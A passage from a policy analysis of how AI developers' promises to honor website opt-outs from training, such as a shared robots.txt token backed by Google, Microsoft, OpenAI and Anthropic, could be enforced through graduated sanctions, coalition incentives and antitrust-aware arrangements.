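| Blocking by a network company | Loss of future pages from many sites | High for crawlers that identify themselves | Minutes to days |
| Loss of a license | One publisher's content | Low under present terms | Weeks or months |

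Since no single row is strong in every column, it would help to combine them. A graduated ladder could use the fast sanctions for ordinary violations and save the slow ones for developers that persist or cheat:

| Step | When it applies | What happens | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | A first violation that looks like an error | The developer has 14 days to reply, fix its crawler and remove the pages from its stored data | The incident register, through the developer's copyright contact |
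| 2. Payment | No adequate reply, or a repeat within a year | A public finding, and a payment to the publisher of four times the license price | An arbitrator, under a contract that developers sign in advance |
| 3. Loss of access | Further repeats, or a disguised crawler | Loss of verified status for 30 days, then longer, and suspension of licenses | Network companies and licensors |
| 4. Fine | Systematic violations, or false records | A fine or damages | The AI Office or a court |
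| 5. Deletion | A hidden dataset, or refusal to stop | Destruction of the dataset and, in the worst cases, withdrawal of the model | A court or the AI Office |

The payment in step 2 is four times the license price because roughly one violation in four is discovered (q is about 24 percent). On average, a developer then pays about as much for a violation as a license would have cost. Where no license price exists, the contract would have to set a standard rate.

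Sanctions that always escalate one step at a time would be too lenient on deliberate cheating. If the chance of detection, q, is 24 percent a year, a developer would take about 17 years on average to be caught four times. A disguised crawler or a hidden dataset should therefore bring the heavier sanctions immediately, while an honest bug should bring only the lightest, however many pages it affected.

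The contract in step 2 is the hardest part to obtain. Developers have so far promised to honor signals without accepting any penalty for breaking that promise. A company that intends to keep its promise gives up little by signing if its rivals sign too and false findings of violations are rare.

Deleting a dataset is a more believable threat than deleting a model. Model deletion has a precedent, since in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But withdrawing a leading developer's main model would disrupt every business that relies on it, so a regulator would probably try to avoid ordering it. Forbidding the developer to use the refused text in its next model would not harm bystanders, and would still take away much of what the developer gained.

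### The objection from archives and researchers

Some defenders of the open web don't want signals to become binding. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, wrote to the IETF's mailing list in July 2025 that adding AI preferences "hijacks robots.txt and twists it into a tool for monetizing the internet." In this message, *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025), he argued that a standard with AI terms would invite legislators to enforce it.

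Kahle's main evidence is that robots.txt often doesn't reflect what a site's owner wants. A technician adds a rule to solve a temporary problem and nobody removes it. A deputy librarian at the Library of Congress told Kahle that a block on a collection of public domain works went against the library's policy, but he couldn't get it removed. Kahle also objects that robots.txt gives large platforms power over what their users publish. Lawenda's finding that platforms write many opt-outs by default supports this objection. If robots.txt rules were legally binding, an archive could be sued for preserving pages that their owners would have let it keep.

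The objection is much stronger against binding access rules than against a binding refusal of training. An archive that saves a page doesn't train a model on it, so a law could enforce `train-ai=n` without restricting the archive. In practice, publishers often restrict access instead. Chowdhury cites a warning by Longpre and colleagues that publishers who react to commercial training crawlers also block archives and researchers, because robots.txt has no way to separate crawlers by purpose. His terms.txt format therefore lists archiving and research as separate purposes, which a site can allow while refusing training or charging for it.

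Exemptions could protect such uses even when a publisher is careless. Article 3 of the EU copyright directive lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and publishers can't remove that right by opting out. Atkinson proposes enforcing website terms against commercial scrapers but exempting nonprofits that mainly do scientific research. Creative Commons has asked the IETF to protect uses in the public interest.

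An exemption for organizations creates a loophole, because companies can train on what a nonprofit collects. LAION is a nonprofit, and commercial image generators have trained on its datasets. Tying the exemption to the use instead would close most of this loophole. An archive could copy and preserve a page that carries a refusal, but it would have to keep the refusal with the copy, and the refusal would bind any company that trained a commercial model on the copy. Researchers could study the page and train a model on it for research, as long as nobody sold the model.

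Kahle's forgotten rules need a different remedy, such as an expiry date. If a refusal had legal force for only two years after someone last confirmed it, the Library of Congress's block would eventually have lapsed. But a photographer who forgot to renew would also lose protection, and a platform could renew millions of defaults with one line of code.

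## Can the leading developers honor a signal that others ignore?

Leading developers can keep honoring opt-outs that others ignore, as long as they don't lose too many customers to those others. This became a practical question on 30 October 2026, when Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to honor the shared training token. Their pledge is a useful start, but it leaves out the uses that tempt developers most and sets no penalty for breaking it.

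### When a partial agreement holds

*On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) describes a cartel that includes only some of the firms in a market. Members keep the price high by producing less. Outsiders sell as much as they like at that price, so they earn more than members. The cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A member may do better to stay even though outsiders earn more, because its departure would lower the price.

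Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applies this test to pollution treaties, where a country that stays out still benefits from other countries' cuts. Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would gain them little.

In a simplified example, ten developers would each lose 10 units by honoring opt-outs. Each developer that honors them helps keep pages open and prevent new laws, which is worth 3 units to every developer, including those that ignore opt-outs. If only one developer honored opt-outs, it would lose 10 units and gain 3, for a net loss of 7.

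If four developers honor opt-outs, each pays 10 and receives 12. None of them leaves, because the other three would then receive only 9 each for a cost of 10, so they would stop too and the one that left would end up with nothing. No outsider joins, because it already gets 12 for free and would net only 5 as a member. An agreement of five would fail because a member that left would get 12 instead of a net 5, since the remaining four would still honor opt-outs.

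| Value of one developer's honoring to each developer | Size of the stable agreement | Total gain from that agreement | Total gain if all ten honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

When honoring is worth a lot to others, even a tiny group will continue by itself, so everyone else can safely stay out.

Penalties on outsiders can hold a large coalition together. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries that share a climate policy charge a tariff on imports from countries that don't. He found that without penalties the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, while small tariffs could sustain a large coalition that cut them a lot.

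In the middle row of the table, a developer that joins loses 10 and gains back 3 from its own restraint, so a penalty of more than 7 on outsiders would lead every developer to join. In the bottom row, a penalty above 4 would be enough. The penalty needed is therefore smallest where an agreement without penalties achieves the smallest share of what it could.

The penalty may depend on how many members impose it. If each member can penalize an outsider by only 1 unit, four members can't get anyone else to join. Once there are eight members, the last two developers join as well. Four founders may need help from publishers, customers or the law to reach eight.

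### What the four companies promised

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the proposal behind the token, is a draft by one Anthropic engineer. The IETF has not endorsed it. Rijo quotes its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site with this group refuses AI training on everything except its press kit. The token goes where a crawler's name normally goes, so existing robots.txt software can read it. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, considers this compatibility its main advantage over the similar mechanism the IETF's working group had already drafted.

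The four companies announced their support on the same day, but their commitments differed slightly. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's post at length, and *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) summarizes Microsoft's. OpenAI published *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Rijo reports that Kelley gave Anthropic's commitment in a message to an IETF mailing list.

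| Company | What refusing through the token covers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training Gemini models and supplying source material for Gemini's answers, unless the site sets Google-Extended separately | 2027 in its post, "early 2027" in its crawler documentation |
| Microsoft | Training only, with a separate setting for AI answers | 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | "Foundational generative AI training" | "In the coming months" |
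| Anthropic | Training as the draft defines it | Work has begun, no date |

OpenAI has promised to honor refusals of "foundational" training, which may be narrower than what the draft covers. The draft uses the IETF's current definition of training, which includes more than foundation models. OpenAI might therefore be able to keep its promise and still train specialized models on refused pages. It says it will give details when it implements the signal.

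Google's promise is broader, but that means publishers give up more by refusing. As Sasson explains, Google offers no way to refuse training while still supplying material for answers in the Gemini app. A publisher that wants readers from Gemini may therefore allow training, which would reduce what Google loses by honoring the token.

Microsoft is also retiring an older opt-out that lets sites limit AI use with NoArchive and NoCache, two page tags that originally controlled whether search engines kept or showed stored copies. The older opt-out will almost certainly end on 1 March 2027, the date given by Schwartz, Rijo and Sasson. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 1 February, but that is the day Microsoft begins honoring the new preferences.

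But some sites could lose the old protection sooner. According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on every page. A publisher that converts a few pages in February would lose the old protection on the rest. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can set a temporary preference on AI answers. Schwartz says this preference will expire on 30 September 2027.

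Pages without a new preference on 1 March will be available for AI answers by default. Since few site owners change such settings by hand, Microsoft could have more usable pages than before, at least for a while.

### The easiest promise to keep

The pledge covers training, where Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a large developer loses little by honoring opt-outs. It leaves out user-triggered fetchers, where developers are much more tempted to ignore opt-outs. Barrett's result would lead us to expect this kind of bargain, in which companies that can't easily punish each other agree to something that makes them give up little.

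Cooper criticizes the pledge for leaving out search and answers. She argues that Google and Microsoft, which together hold nearly all of the web search market, could have made it simple for a site to accept search and refuse training. The IETF group had already mostly agreed on a definition of search. She adds that the industry's attention has shifted from training to how models use pages when answering.

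The companies have not promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl's. For this reason, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing," according to Abu-Fadel, though he still thought it worth having as one more tool. His objection is serious because refused pages easily reach developers indirectly.

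The publisher coalition SPUR has two other complaints. Alex Springer, its technical lead, called the companies' decision to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper thinks the token could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. Publishers would then use a format they had little part in choosing, although its borrowed vocabulary came out of two years of open discussion.

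Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site refuses it. Springer is right in practice, because a developer that believes the law allows it to train on public pages will treat a missing token as permission. Formally, though, a site without the token has stated no preference, as Sasson explains.

The companies give practical reasons for supporting the token. OpenAI says it saves website operators from maintaining separate rules for every provider. Google told Schwartz that it was responding to publishers, civil society and regulators who had asked for an easier way to opt out. Google also argues that sites can start using the agreed definition of training while the discussion of other uses continues. These are good reasons for a common format, but they don't explain why a company would keep honoring the token once doing so became expensive.

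Developers have lost no training data so far by honoring the signal, because no robots.txt file contained the token when Kelley proposed it, and the draft doesn't count a rule for all crawlers as a training refusal. They will lose more as sites add the token, and the loss could jump if a large platform put it into its standard template. Developers could then dismiss the refusals as defaults that site owners hadn't chosen, as advertising companies did with Do Not Track.

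### Easier to check, or only cheaper to promise?

With one common signal, the same planted page can test all four companies, and an auditor has to look for only one group in an archived robots.txt file. If one company finds that another has trained on a refused page, they can't disagree about whether the publisher meant the refusal to apply to that other company. This should make it easier for rivals to agree on when someone has defected.

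But the token could make violations harder to see in server logs. If a publisher disallows GPTBot by name, a visit from GPTBot is evidence that OpenAI broke the rule. The token covers only how a page is used after it is fetched, so a training crawler can visit without violating it. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) points out that under the draft a developer may choose not to fetch a refused page but doesn't have to. If publishers replaced their old rules with the token, they would lose one of the few violations they can detect themselves. They can avoid this by keeping both, as Sasson recommends. Pages that carry only the token also stay open to every developer that hasn't joined.

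Phillips notes that private licenses can override the token, so finding a refused page in a training set doesn't prove defection. An auditor would need to see the developer's contracts as well as its data.

Abu-Fadel reports a count by ScalePost, which tracks AI traffic for publishers, covering more than 50 publisher properties. The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That share is less damning than it looks, because a crawler can reuse its copy of the file for a day. It comes to about 50,000 requests a day, or up to 1,000 per property, which could easily be enough to keep the copies current. The count also doesn't show what the crawlers did after reading the file.

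For now, the token has mainly made it easier for developers to promise to honor the signal. It would also make defection easier to catch if someone ran the test pages and audits, but none of the four companies has offered to pay for them or open its records.

### No penalty and no common deadline

The pledge includes no penalty for breaking it, but a public promise may create some legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission has often treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and it could try the same argument about a broken promise to publishers. Developers that promise nothing avoid this risk, so they have a reason not to join. The risk also gives members a reason to keep their promises vague.

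Only Microsoft has named the day it will start. OpenAI has set no date, which matters a little more in its case because it already missed its own deadline for Media Manager. Different start dates do little harm while few sites use the token. But if many sites adopted it before every company had started, a late starter could train on pages that its rivals were already leaving out.

Some of the promises also sound conditional. Google aims to support the token "along with other AI providers," and OpenAI says it will keep adapting its practices "in view of appropriate controls and fairness." Every trigger strategy has conditions, so these aren't necessarily a weakness. But the companies haven't said what would make them stop honoring the signals, so a rival can't tell which conduct would end the arrangement.

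All four companies expect to train models for years, so they could lose future cooperation by ignoring the signal. But a company that expected one developer to pull decisively ahead by 2028 would have little reason to protect an arrangement that only begins in 2027.

### Competition from outside the pledge

In the pollution example, an outsider benefits from the members' restraint without harming them. An AI developer that trains on refused pages may also take customers from the members. The two-developer game gives a rough idea of how much of this loss members can withstand.

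Suppose all outsiders ignore opt-outs and make up some share of a member's competition. If that share is zero, the earlier payoffs apply, and a member gets 10 if every member honors opt-outs and 16 if it alone defects. If the share is 100 percent, a member gets 3 by honoring and 6 by defecting, as it would against a rival that always defects. Assume that payoffs change linearly between these extremes and that members notice each other's defections before the next period.

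| Outsiders' share of competition | All members honor | One member defects | All members defect | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 14 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 12 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 11 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 10 | 6 | None |

With a discount factor of 0.9, members can keep honoring opt-outs while outsiders make up as much as half of the competition. In a race with a 20 percent chance per period that someone pulls decisively ahead, the effective discount factor is 0.72 and the limit drops to about 29 percent. If the outsiders' share is above 57 percent, members would be better off if they all defected, so threats among them would not keep them honoring opt-outs.

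Nobody has measured these payoffs, but the calculation suggests that one large outsider matters more than many small ones. Meta, the obvious large outsider, has not committed to the token, though its spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, according to Abu-Fadel. Meta can stay out without defecting, since its training crawler obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' test and a publisher can still refuse that crawler by name.

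Meta's business terms are less reassuring. *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Meta had removed AI training from a clause about crawling its business users' sites but kept the permission to crawl them. Meta stopped claiming consent to training in that clause, but the change does not commit it to refrain from training.

Developers abroad vary in whether they honor opt-outs. ByteDance's crawler ignored robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' test, while the Swiss Apertus team honors opt-outs strictly. The AI Act's copyright rules apply to any developer that sells models in Europe, but they would be much harder to enforce against one that releases its models for free and has no European business.

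Independent scrapers pose a different problem because they sell pages to developers and mostly don't compete with them for users. Springer has said that companies can get publishers' material faster through free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel than by negotiating a license (Abu-Fadel, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, 2026). So the main danger from scrapers is that members themselves will buy from them. The four companies could remove that danger by extending their promise to every page they train on, whoever fetched it.

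### Benefits that only members get

A penalty on outsiders can simply be a benefit they don't receive, which, unlike retaliation, harms no publisher.

Network companies could reserve verified status for developers that honor the token and sign their requests. Publishers could similarly offer better license terms to developers that honor everyone's opt-outs. SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. Its larger members could offer these developers quicker contracts or lower prices, though the members would have to accept somewhat less money to protect others.

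Google and Microsoft control the most powerful benefit, the search results that other companies' chatbots use to answer questions. Both could require customers who use these results to honor the token when they train models. A developer that needs fresh pages would find this requirement hard to refuse.

It would also give two search companies a great deal of power over their rivals. One of Microsoft's new settings for publishers can already help its own business. Sasson explains that a site can keep its pages available to Copilot and Bing while refusing Web IQ, Microsoft's service for supplying source material to other companies. Publishers may have good reasons to want this choice, but each one that uses it gives Copilot material that Microsoft's customers can't get from Web IQ.

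European law might get outsiders to honor the token without giving anyone such power. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must respect widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, and four of the largest developers could make the token widely adopted by using it. Meta did not sign the code but still needs a policy for identifying opt-outs, and it would have trouble explaining why it couldn't read one that its main competitors read. The AI Office would still have to accept this argument and act on it.

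### Antitrust limits on joint punishment

Developers can't safely agree to punish a company that breaks the pledge, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, including agreements not to deal with another company. If Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly cut off a developer that ignored opt-outs, that developer could call it an illegal boycott. Its case would be stronger if the four also competed with it for customers, as they would with Meta.

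A recent lawsuit makes the risk more concrete. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Three of the four companies behind the token are therefore already defending themselves against a claim based on public statements.

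The token is probably easier to defend than a slowdown. It leaves each company free to compete in every other way, and it lets website owners decide which pages to withhold. The different start dates and scopes also suggest that the companies decided separately. But they announced their support on the same day, and Rijo notes that they gave almost identical reasons. A lawyer could present that as evidence of coordination, particularly if the companies later agreed on how to punish violations.

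Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Such a waiver might not cover agreements about training data.

The legal risk would be lower if the companies agreed only on the format and on how to establish the facts. An independent body could publish findings about violations, and each developer, publisher and network company could then decide for itself how to respond. Publishers would need similar caution, because competing newspapers that jointly decided to block one developer could face the same objection. Punishment is less certain when companies decide separately, so this solution works best when they have their own reasons to respond. A publisher that wants to sell licenses has such a reason, and so does a search company whose contract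 the violator has broken.
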